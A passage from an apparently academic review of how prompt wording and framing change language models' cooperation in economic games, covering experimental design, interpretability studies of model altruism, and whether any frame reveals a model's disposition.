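A model that always defects gets a perfect score, and so does one that picks at random. The score also makes large shifts look small. A model that moved from 30% to 70% cooperation, about as much as people did between the Community Game and the Wall Street Game, would score 0.88. It is better to report the two cooperation rates and use the score only as a summary.

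Using the largest difference causes another problem, because a large gap is more likely to arise by chance when more frames are tested. With 30 runs per frame, a model with a 50% chance of cooperating under each of a study's ten frames would score only about 0.94 on average.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest also measuring how strongly a model responds to payoffs, to detect models that ignore the game. But their formula sets this sensitivity to zero for any model that cooperates in more than half of its prisoner's dilemmas, so it can't distinguish generous models from those that ignore the payoffs. A simpler check is to use the same frames with a game in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff, such as the prisoner's delight. A model that also defects in that game isn't using the payoffs.

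Their published scores also include the arbitrary 30% reduction mentioned earlier, which moves every score closer to 1. It raises GPT-4's score in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.05 to 0.34, and its average over four games from about 0.50 to 0.65. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call this conservative, and it is if the aim is to show that frames matter at all. But it isn't conservative for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because it makes the model look more stable than it was. Their narrow confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they describe only the sampling error around the adjusted scores.

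### When models play each other

A change in wording can have a larger effect when two models play each other, because each reacts to the other's moves. Ye and colleagues measure this as

A = S(model) − S(fixed)

S(model) is the size of the change in cooperation when two copies of the model play each other. S(fixed) is the average size of the change when the model plays the four fixed programs, ignoring whether cooperation rose or fell. If A is positive, the change was larger between the copies. Ye and colleagues call this amplification.

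Replacing the paragraph about the character with the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points against its copy and by 27.1 against the programs, so A, the difference between the two changes, was 48.1 points. It was 46.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 28.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −8.8 for DeepSeek V3.2. The figures given earlier for moral wording imply much smaller values of A, about 8 points for GPT-5.2, −5 for Claude, 6 or 7 for Gemini and 1 for DeepSeek.

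When a model plays against a program, only one player reads the new wording, but when two copies of the model play each other, both read it. A larger effect between copies is therefore unsurprising even if neither reacts to the other, and the word "amplification" can mislead because it suggests that interaction alone enlarged the effect. An experimenter could isolate the effect of interaction by changing the wording for only one copy and measuring how much the other's play changes. To study the frame itself, it is simpler to use a single round or only the first move, before players can react to each other.

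### Many wordings instead of many runs

The 8-point margin given earlier for 300 runs of each wording comes from the standard error of the difference between two rates near one half, which is √(0.25/300 + 0.25/300), or about 4.1 percentage points. (A true gap of 8 points would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap has to be about 11 points.)

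This calculation covers only the randomness of repeated runs. It shows whether these two particular prompts differ, but a different wording of the same two frames might give a different answer. Suppose paraphrases of a frame have cooperation rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error for the gap between the frames then depends mostly on the number of paraphrases:

| Paraphrases per frame | Runs of each | Margin of error |
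|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | ±29 points |
| 1 | 3,000 | ±28 points |
| 10 | 30 | ±12 points |
| 30 | 10 | ±9 points |

Running one wording ten times as often reduces the margin by only a point, while spreading the original 300 runs over ten wordings cuts it by more than half. Repetition adds even less for four of the five models Pal and colleagues tested, because they ran those models at temperature 0, where repeated runs mostly return the same answer. A result of 50 out of 50 is then not much more informative than one out of one, and it doesn't show what the model would do if the sentence were "Earn as many points as you can."

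Sharing sentence templates between the frames helps further. Each template has the same structure and length in both frames, and only the words that belong to the frame change. Suppose three templates give these cooperation rates:

| Template | Community | Business | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| 2 | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| 3 | 80% | 69% | 11 |

Within each template, the community frame raises cooperation by 11 to 15 points. Cooperation rates vary by 45 points or more across templates with the same frame, so comparing community template 2 with business template 3 would wrongly suggest that the business frame makes the model more cooperative. If the gaps between frames had been 40, −25 and 25 points, their average would be about the same, but the result would depend mostly on the template.

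Three templates are too few for a convincing test, even with such consistent gaps. If the frame made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to favour either frame, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. With six templates, this falls to about 3%. The test has to count templates rather than runs, because otherwise thousands of runs of two unusual sentences would look like overwhelming evidence.

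### Checking that the model understood the game

Every template should list the cooperative option first in half of its runs, with the letters swapped as well. Because both frames then use both orders equally often, a preference for the first option or for a letter can't favour one frame. Such a preference can still push cooperation towards 50% and make the framing shift look smaller, so the results for each order are worth reporting separately.

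The experimenter should also check that the model can work out the payoffs under each frame. They can ask it how much each player gets if only one cooperates, which action is better for the other player, and whether there will be another round. They should ask in a separate conversation, because asking just before the decision could lead the model to the textbook argument for defection.

The prompt in the payoff-scaling study told a story about a criminal interrogation and described each player as either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 235B cooperated with its partner in 7% of decisions when described as cooperative and in 80% when described as selfish. The researchers suggest that it may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators. They checked that the recorded penalties matched the intended game, but not that the models understood the game. Asking the models which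 option helps the other suspect could have revealed a misunderstanding.

If a model fails the questions under one frame but not the other, dropping the failed runs could create a gap between the frames. This could happen if, for instance, a long story about neighbours confuses the model mainly when it would have defected. It is safer to rewrite the harder frame until the model answers equally well under both. Unreadable answers also need their own category. The payoff-scaling study asked again after an unreadable answer and recorded a defection after three failures. The study limited such cases to 2%, so they can't explain Grok's large swings, but a moral dilemma might produce many more refusals than a payoff table does.

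A basic version of this design has two frames, ten shared templates, two option orders and 15 runs of each combination, for a total of 600 decisions per model. The most expensive model in the payoff-scaling study cost $67 for 40,000 decisions, so at that price 600 decisions would cost about a dollar. Models that reason at length and versions with different goals would cost more.

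## Why wording changes a model's choice

A well-controlled experiment can establish that the words "community project" raise a model's contribution by 5 tokens, but not why they do. The frame may change

- what the model expects the other player to do
- what it treats as appropriate in that setting
- what it infers the user wants
- which texts from its training the prompt resembles.

The explanations overlap, since a model learned much of what it treats as appropriate from its training texts, but they lead to different predictions. An experimenter can test these predictions by asking the model to forecast the partner's move under each frame, telling it the partner's move in advance, or using a dictator game, where the recipient has no move to predict. The experimenter can also compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version its developer later trained to follow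 instructions.

| The frame works through | Forecast of the partner's move | Partner's move known | Dictator game | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Differs between frames | No framing shift | Little or no shift | No clear prediction |
| Appropriateness | May differ | Shift remains | Shift remains | No clear prediction |
| The user's wishes | Need not differ | Shift remains | Shift remains | Smaller shift than in the tuned model |
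| Resemblance to training texts | May differ | Shift remains if the familiar words do | Depends on the texts | Shift already present |

No single test establishes why wording changes a model's choice. For example, a change in predictions of what others will do when the framing changes fits more than one explanation, because both people and models can use a norm to make those predictions.

### When the partner thinks alike

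In the belief account of human cooperation, players who expect cooperation return it only because they are reluctant to exploit a cooperator. A language model might also cooperate because its partner could be a copy of the same model. If both copies are likely to make the same decision, a model that cooperates can expect its partner to cooperate too.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator got nothing. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its points and described the other agent's decision-making as X% similar to the model's own. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with ten samples at each value.

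When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. GPT-4o, the one older model, chose more or less at random and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

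The thresholds are roughly what a selfish calculation would produce. Suppose the partner would normally defect, but cooperates with probability b if the model cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is worth more when b is above 1/2. A model could also read the score as the chance that the partner makes the same move, and assume that the partner otherwise makes the opposite one. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b), so the threshold is 3/4.

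Changing the payoffs helps distinguish these readings. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated, the first calculation became 5b against 1, with a threshold of 20%, and the second became 5b against b + 6(1 − b), with a threshold of 60%. In this version and one with 7 extra points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%, which fits the first reading much better. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves both thresholds unchanged, made no real difference.

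Changing what a model expects of its partner can therefore take several current models from never cooperating to always cooperating, without any new concern for the partner. This is good evidence that expectations can change a model's choice as a frame does, but not that frames work by changing expectations, because the experiment varied information about the partner rather than the story around the game. That would require showing that the word "community" makes a model expect a like-minded partner.

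Some of the results don't look like careful inference. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. When the score was described as coming from a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when it reached 100%. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same comparison in terms of differences, so they may be responding partly to the friendly connotations of the word "similar".

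GPT-5.4 mini's constant defection is also ambiguous. In its written reasoning, the model tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't influence. A model that reasons this way may well expect a similar partner to act as it does, and still defect. The experimenter can't tell from its choices whether the score changed its forecast of the partner's choice, and so has to ask for the forecast as well.

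### Asking for a forecast

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a way to elicit beliefs that would suit this purpose, although the paper concerns general decisions rather than games with a partner. The researchers give the model the evidence and ask for the probability of an event, without showing any actions or payoffs. They make each request in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its forecast to fit a choice it has just made, and they average five answers.

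A game needs a small change because the partner's payoffs are part of the evidence about what the partner will do. The experimenter could present the full game under each frame but ask only how likely the partner is to cooperate, and ask for the model's own choice in separate conversations.

Different forecasts can explain different choices only if the model responds to what it expects. Teo measured this response in the public goods game by telling Qwen 2.5 models what the others contributed on average, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and recording each model's contribution 20 times at each step. At a temperature of 0.7, each extra token in the others' average raised the contribution by 0.18 tokens for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.57 for the one with 32 billion. People who cooperate conditionally add about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens.

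These slopes show how much of a framing shift could be explained by changed expectations. If a community story raised the 32-billion-parameter model's forecast of the others' average from 8 tokens to 12, its own contribution should rise by about 2.3 tokens. If the contribution rose by 6, something else would have to account for the other 3.7. For the smaller model, the same change in forecast would explain a rise of only 0.7 tokens.

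Expectations about what others will give might explain why the larger Qwen models contributed less under competitive wording, but not why the smaller ones contributed more. Teo's main results give the slopes by model size and temperature but not by wording, so they can't show whether wording still changes contributions once the model knows what others give.

The sequential prisoner's dilemma that Engel and colleagues ran in 2023 comes close to testing whether wording affects a model's choice by changing what it expects the other player to do. The second copy of GPT-4 in each pair already knew the first one's move. If "competition" lowered cooperation only by making GPT-4 pessimistic about the other player, a second player that had just seen cooperation should have cooperated equally often under every frame. The final round would provide the clearest evidence, since in earlier rounds the second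 player still had to guess what would happen next.

### Inside a dictator game

In the dictator game the partner makes no move, so expectations about the partner's move have little effect on the model's choice. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compares this game with the prisoner's dilemma, starting both with 100 points and the same opening words. The reasoning model o1 cooperated far less than GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma but gave away only slightly less in the dictator game. If a community frame showed the same pattern, with a large effect in the prisoner's dilemma and almost none in the dictator game, that would suggest the frame works by changing what the model expects its partner to do.

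Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used the dictator game to look for the internal causes of giving. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to divide $100 with another player and answer only with a number. Two otherwise identical prompts called the model either a "generous decision maker" or a "selfish decision maker". It gave away an average of 49.1% when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish. With neither word in the prompt it gave 46.4%, so nearly all of the difference comes from "selfish".

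As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these lists as combinations of a few *features* from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the model's activity under the two prompts and kept features whose activity also differed in the same direction across eight further pairs of prompts with different wordings or amounts. They selected 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the total, mostly in the middle layers.

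The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at which output words it made more likely. Some features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", while others promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal". Of the features related to fairness or self-interest, about a third related to fairness and two thirds to self-interest.

They then kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning tasks with those recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number of features associated with quick judgements lowered giving by 1.0 point, and replacing random features from the rest of the selection lowered it by 0.6. The persona words made a difference of 27 points, so the 328 features accounted for a substantial part of the effect but not all of it.

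In another test, Zhang and colleagues combined the differences into a single direction and added it to the model's activity under a prompt with no persona. Depending on the sign, this moved giving towards an even split or towards nothing. The same direction, unadjusted, also raised and lowered contributions in a four-player public goods game. In a trust game, where the model could send money to a player who might return some of it, the average amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with one sign and fell to 2.8% with the other.

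This carry-over suggests that sharing in the public goods game depends partly on something other than predicting the other players, because the researchers found the direction in a game where there was nothing to predict. It is less clear that this is altruism. Pushing the model towards generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game, which fits a preference for even splits better, since a more altruistic player should accept less.

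Another possible explanation is that some of these features simply make the model more likely to write 50 or 0. The model had to answer with a number, and the list of fairness words includes "50", "40" and "60", while the list of self-interested words includes "0". Zhang and colleagues found that the intervention barely affected the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which rules out a general shift in numbers. But the intervention would probably change a free choice of how much to give more easily than the answer to a puzzle with one correct answer.

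The main gap in the evidence on framing is that the words "generous" and "selfish" tell the model how to behave, while ordinary frames may work through other features. A researcher could test this by recording the same features under a community story and a business story, then swapping their values. If contributions followed the swapped values, the two stories would be acting through the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues found. Separate ratings of what is appropriate under each story would then help to show whether that mechanism involves norms. Until then, the idea that framing works by changing what seems appropriate is well supported for people but mostly conjecture for models.

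### Before and after instruction tuning

There is more direct evidence that models choose based on resemblance to training texts. Ong found that models kept choosing the word "cooperate" in a named prisoner's dilemma even after the word was reassigned to the selfish action. A model following a norm of kindness should have switched to the other word.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, removed the familiar wording step by step. They tested four models from 2024 in 50-round games between copies, with the models answering directly and without reasoning. The cooperation rates, in percent, were:

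| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Labels changed to "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the options had their usual names. Changing two words cut their cooperation by 42 to 64 percentage points. Each condition had only three to five sampled runs, but a fall from near-constant cooperation to roughly half is hard to explain by chance.

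Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated which answer the 8B model favoured at each layer. It favoured "Defect" for about the first three quarters of its layers, then the probability of "Cooperate" rose to 95% before the last layer cut it to 39%. The late shift disappeared when the options were labelled "Circle" and "Square". The base version of the model already had the pattern, so instruction tuning didn't create it. One would expect this if the words carry associations from the training texts.

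However, the internal pattern explains the model's choices less well than Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim. When the prompt no longer named the game, the 8B model's cooperation rose from 2% to 51%, while its internal pattern hardly changed. They also claim that the final internal probabilities rank three models in the same order as the models' cooperation rates when they reason step by step. This ranking depends on counting Llama 3 70B as fully cooperative, but in their own results it defected almost all the time in that condition. The evidence that labels change behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for the proposed mechanism.

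Larger comparisons of base and tuned models mostly measure how much the models cooperate, and their results conflict. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several games. When players could see the last 40 rounds, the tuned versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games with two options. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 54% for the base models to 16% after training on examples and 12% after the final stage. But Teo found that instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models contributed more than their base versions at the start and continued to do so.

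The length of the games may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that letting players see 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 8 and 11 points in the two tuned stages, but by only 1 point in the base models. If tuned models react more strongly to a defection, they could start out generous and still end up cooperating less. The base models' 54% cooperation rate may reflect indifference to the payoffs rather than generosity, since it stayed between 53% and 54% when the benefit of cooperating fell by more than half.

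Neither result shows whether tuning makes a model more sensitive to framing. Testing this requires calculating the framing shift separately for each version of the model. Teo's experiment provides the necessary data, because it tested neutral, cooperative and competitive wordings on base and tuned models of every size. If the shift is about as large in the base models, the training texts are the more likely source. If it appears only after tuning, the model may have learned to look for what the user wants.

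Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability, and attributed this to training. That seems right, but developers differ in both the texts they train on and the tuning that follows, so the finding doesn't separate their effects.

### What the user seems to want

Models respond to goals that users state, as Pal and colleagues showed by adding goal sentences to their prompts. A model may also infer an unstated goal from a frame, for example by taking "community project" as a request to be generous, but for ordinary frames this is still a conjecture.

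If wording changes a model's choice only because the model is filling in a missing goal, the effect should shrink when the prompt states the goal. Yet moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation even though Ye and colleagues told it to maximise its points under both wordings. This counts somewhat against that explanation. However, only the standard prompt asked for the most points "over all rounds". A model could also have read "exploit them" as a hint that the user wanted points, but not by every possible means.

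Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that tuning can make models more responsive to instructions. They showed models the same past rounds and told them either that the game was ending or that it would almost certainly continue and they should maximise their long-run score. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the second instruction increased restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 after training on examples, and 25 after the final training stage. The effect did not grow steadily in most of the other games. The instructions also changed the incentives, so a better test would keep the game fixed and vary only the user's apparent preference, for example by saying that the user studies either generosity or competition.

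### Reasons that models give

The reason a model gives for a choice may not be what caused it. For example, GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed when Ye and colleagues put its character description into a bullet list. An explanation based only on trust, payoffs or the risk of exploitation would omit the effect of the formatting.

The similarity experiment has the same problem. Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout. The argument that similar agents will choose alike became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for everyone's total payoff was mostly absent. This pattern fits the thresholds, which is a good reason to take the reasoning seriously. But however sensible its argument sounds, a model that also cooperates because of matching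 coin tosses can't be relying only on sound evidence that its partner thinks as it does.

Forecasts and moral ratings are also written answers, so they need the same caution. An experimenter can check them by changing the circumstance cited in the answer. If the stated reason for contributing is that the neighbours will probably contribute too, the experimenter can write in the next prompt that none of them has contributed. If the reason is that the neighbours will meet again, the experimenter can rule that out. If the model still contributes just as much, its choice didn't depend on the stated reason.

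## Which framing shows a model's disposition

Knowing why wording changes a model's choices doesn't settle which of those choices, if any, show how it is disposed to share. A disposition is a stable tendency that predicts what the model will do in situations nobody has tested yet. Imagine two models that play the same game under four frames, with these cooperation rates:

| | Community | Business | Ethical | Game |
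|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Model B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Model A has the higher sharing rate under two frames and the lower rate under the other two. To say which model is more inclined to share, a researcher could rely on one frame, average all four, or describe the whole pattern. The researcher could also conclude that the question has no answer, because each rate is a property of the model and prompt together.

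### The neutral frame

A neutral frame adds the least context to the payoffs. Other researchers can easily reproduce it, and it contains no story about neighbours or executives that might affect one model more than another. The plain game is the closest of the four to neutral, so by this standard B shares more than A.

Players interpret a bare payoff table through their own associations, as Engel and Rand's work suggested for people. A model may also treat the table as a textbook exercise, and a check for evaluation awareness can miss this. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, point out a similar problem with prompts that hide the purpose of an experiment. The model has to infer the missing context, and may infer a different one in each condition.

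Their own results suggest this guessing may matter less than one would fear. They tested eight models on a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. One prompt told the model that it was a participant and should choose what it most preferred, while another told it to predict what a human participant would choose. The choice of model affected play more than the choice of prompt.

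However, three of the eight models had less than a 23% chance of passing the comprehension test, and a model that doesn't understand the game may well play it the same way under any prompt. Both prompts also used the same bare list of payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always cooperated in the stories of *GT-HarmBench* and never in the bare tables, so a model's behavior in a plain version can be a very poor guide to its behavior in others. A neutral frame is a convenient reference point for comparing models, but there is no reason to think it shows a model's disposition more accurately than other frames do.

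### The frame closest to deployment

A model's willingness to share matters most when it has something real to allocate. Robinson and Burden designed their stories to resemble situations models might face in use. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks models prefer, went further by requiring its twenty models to perform the tasks they chose. Most earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer.

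A sharing experiment could do the same with a resource the model needs. For example, a model could have 20 searches to answer a difficult question and be allowed to give some of them to another agent that has its own question. If the model gave away 10, it would have only 10 left to answer its question.

But deployments differ. The same model may buy supplies for a company and divide a charity's budget. Even "business" is too broad, since GPT-4o cooperated much less in Robinson and Burden's stories about US business than in their general business stories. The company that deploys a model can also rewrite the prompt at any time. Montero-Porras and colleagues note that deployers control the sentence around a pre-filled amount, often without realising that it affects the result.

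A company with a single use for a model may not need to know the model's general disposition. It can test the exact prompt it plans to use, and test again whenever the prompt or the model changes. This doesn't work for a developer whose model will run under thousands of prompts that other people have yet to write.

### The average over many frames

If no single framing is special, an alternative is to average a model's behaviour across many framings. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes how personality psychologists did this with people, whose behaviour in one situation is only weakly related to their behaviour in another.

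Averaging works because the peculiarities of individual situations cancel out. Suppose that across many models, cooperation rates under any two frames have a correlation of *r*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between the average over *k* frames and the average over *k* other frames of the same general kind:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When the correlation between single frames is only 0.2, the correlation between averages over 20 frames is 0.83, which is high enough to rank models quite reliably.

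The same average is much worse at predicting what a model will do under one new frame. Under the same assumptions, its correlation with the rate in that frame is 0.41, and adding more frames to the average cannot raise it above √0.2, or about 0.45. Mischel and Shoda compare averages to climate. San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but knowing this is little help in predicting tomorrow's weather.

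An average also depends on its weights. With equal weights, A cooperates 52.5% of the time and B 45%, so A ranks first. If business makes up 70% of the cases and the other frames 10% each, A's average is

0.7 × 20% + 0.1 × (90% + 70% + 30%) = 33%

and B ranks first. If the other three frames share the remaining weight equally, the models change places when business reaches about 42%.

Equal weighting is also a choice, because how much each subject counts depends on how finely the researcher divides the frames. Five of Robinson and Burden's ten topics are about politics, three about business, one about social events and one about sport. With equal weight on each topic, GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 48%. With equal weight on each of the four areas, the rates are 58% and 42%, so the gap grows from 11 points to 16.

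GPT-4o-mini would rank above DeepSeek-R1 under any weighting of the four results from Backmann and colleagues' two games, because it scored higher in both, with and without the moral stories. When each of two models scores higher under a different framing, as A and B do, evaluators should choose the weights based on the intended use and report the separate rates next to the average.

### If-then profiles

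Mischel and Shoda argue that averaging a person's behavior across situations loses much of what distinguishes that person from others. In their theory, personality includes stable "if-then" patterns, such as a child becoming aggressive when an adult gives a warning but not when another child is friendly. Two children can be equally aggressive on average but react to different provocations.

Their main evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The observers recorded how children behaved when another child teased, provoked or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child's behavior in each situation with the camp average for that situation, to remove the effects that situations had on children in general. They then checked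 whether each child's pattern across situations on one set of occasions resembled the same child's pattern on another set.

If the remaining variation had been noise, these patterns would have had an average correlation of about zero. The correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. Prosocial talk is the closest of these to sharing, so the support for stable patterns is weakest for the behavior most relevant here. A researcher can measure a model's profile much more precisely, though, by running the same prompt hundreds of times, because the model has no memory of earlier runs.

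The comparison with the group average is worth copying. Suppose the average model cooperates 80% of the time with friends and 30% with executives. A model with rates of 90% and 40% has a large framing shift, but it is only 10 points more cooperative than average in both settings. A model with rates of 60% and 50% has a small shift but is much more unusual, because it is 20 points less cooperative than average with friends and 20 points more cooperative with executives.

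Profiles may be no more than lists. Model A's four rates describe what it did under four frames and don't predict what it would do under a fifth. Mischel and Shoda faced the same problem with people, since knowing how a child behaves in the woodworking room says little about how the child behaves elsewhere. They solved this by describing situations by features that occur in many places. Teasing can happen in the woodworking room, the dining hall or the playground, and a child who reacts badly to it should do so in all three.

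Model A might cooperate whenever the prompt mentions people who will benefit, or it might defect whenever the prompt mentions profit or winning. Both rules fit the four rates reasonably well. A new frame could distinguish them, such as one in which two firms can each put some of their profits towards an injured worker's treatment. Model A would cooperate often under the first rule and rarely under the second.

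Mischel and Shoda also warn that the features have to matter to the individuals and not just to the researcher. The features that affect a model's behavior may be quite unlike those that matter to people. For example, GPT-5.2's cooperation depended heavily on whether its character description was a paragraph or a bullet list.

### A property of the model and the prompt together

Several papers from 2026 abandon the idea that cooperation is a property of the model. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that when a benchmark tests responses to pre-filled amounts with one prompt, its result "belongs to the specific prompt-model pair, not to the model alone". *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* concludes that researchers shouldn't treat measures of cooperation as fixed traits. The case for this view is strong, because if trivial changes to a sentence can move a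 model from one extreme to the other, there is no obvious reason to call one of the results the model's own.

Yet models differ consistently when they receive the same prompt. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. The shared prompt can't explain this gap by itself. In the payoff-scaling study, most of the variation in cooperation across conditions came from which model was playing and how that model responded to the language of the prompt. Wang and Zhang compared models from 11 families and found that susceptibility to framing also differs between models.

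A defender of the no-frame view can reply that a difference between models under one prompt may be specific to that prompt. GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games and far more in the stories of *GT-HarmBench*. Pre-filled amounts produced a similar reversal. With the plainest of the four sentences, they had a strong effect on GPT-5.4 and a moderate one on Llama 3.3 in the common-pool game, but almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and a very strong one on Llama 3.3 in the threshold game.

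However, a tendency can depend on the circumstances and still belong to the thing that has it. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and solubility in water is still a property of salt. In the threshold game, pre-filled amounts had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 under any of the four sentences, which is a repeatable fact about that model in that game. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts heavily against describing a model's cooperation with a single number, but less against describing it with a profile of how it varies with circumstances. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether a large and varied enough set of prompts would give a stable estimate.

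### When a constant rate is a fault

Model B's rate never changes, but this alone doesn't make it the better model. Invariance is separate from cooperativeness, since a model can also get a perfect robustness score by always defecting or by choosing at random.

Behaving the same way under every framing is not always desirable either. Friends and competitors may deserve different treatment, since a friend may have helped before or be relying on a promise, while a competitor may be proposing to fix prices at customers' expense. A model that treats a friend and a cartel member alike has missed a relevant difference, even if the payoff table is the same. Model A's 20% cooperation rate in business would be sensible if cooperating meant joining a cartel, but much harder to defend if it meant honouring a contract.

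Two studies show insensitivity that looks like a fault, although both changed the game itself and not just its wording. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated less when the experimenters shuffled partners than when pairs stayed together, which makes sense because a partner who leaves can't return a favour. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, Falcon and Gemma stayed close to that level, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed.

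*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports on a game in which a group must reach a target together or risk losing what its members have kept. Suppose six players have 40 tokens each and the target is 120. If everyone gives 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each loses all 40 with probability *p*, keeping 40(1 − *p*) on average. Giving 20 each is therefore better on average when *p* is above one half. When *p* is zero, each player who gives 20 tokens loses them without any benefit.

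Most of the five models in the study gave roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk, including none. The prompt may have encouraged this, since stating a group target and a fixed number of rounds suggests dividing one by the other. Either way, contributing a lot regardless of whether it helps anybody is weak evidence of generosity.

Whether a shift in how much a model shares is a fault depends on what caused it. Some features of a setting, such as a promise, the partner's past behaviour, the chance of meeting again, or harm to outsiders, are good reasons to act differently. A bullet list or the letter attached to an option is not a reason to share more or less.

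A name such as the "Community Game" is harder to judge. If both players have seen the name, it can help each expect the other to cooperate, so responding to it is reasonable. In a dictator game, there is nobody to coordinate with, so a large shift caused by the name alone would be harder to justify.

### What models say and what they choose

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between a model's stated preferences, which are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences, which are the choices it makes in concrete situations. Asking a model how generous it is may be simpler than testing it under dozens of frames, but it elicits only stated preferences.

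Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models' stated altruism with their choices. Each model rated 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7 and answered 17 questions with one selfish and one generous option, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Converted to a scale from 0% to 100%, the ratings averaged 77.5%, but the models chose the generous option only 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with 89% for its ratings and 56% for its choices, while GPT-4o's figures were 73% and 71%.

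Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, but the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65, rescaled as (5.65 − 1)/6 = 0.775. Mostly agreeing with statements about helping others is not the same as predicting a generous choice 77.5% of the time.

The correlation between ratings and choices, which doesn't depend on this conversion, was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so the ratings might be useless or quite informative for predicting which models choose generously. The questions also asked what a friend should do. A model can recommend that someone else donate $100 even if it wouldn't give up anything of its own.

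The available options also mattered a great deal. In a pilot study, Andric included a balanced option between the selfish and generous ones, and every model chose it every time. The differences between models appeared only after he removed it.

Andric's scenarios vary what is at stake as well as the wording, so they don't show how well a self-rating matches a model's choices across frames with equivalent payoffs. One rating is unlikely to be enough. GPT-4o's average scores in the experiment by Backmann and colleagues ranged from 8% to 86%, depending on the game and on whether there was a moral story, and no single self-rating can match all of them.

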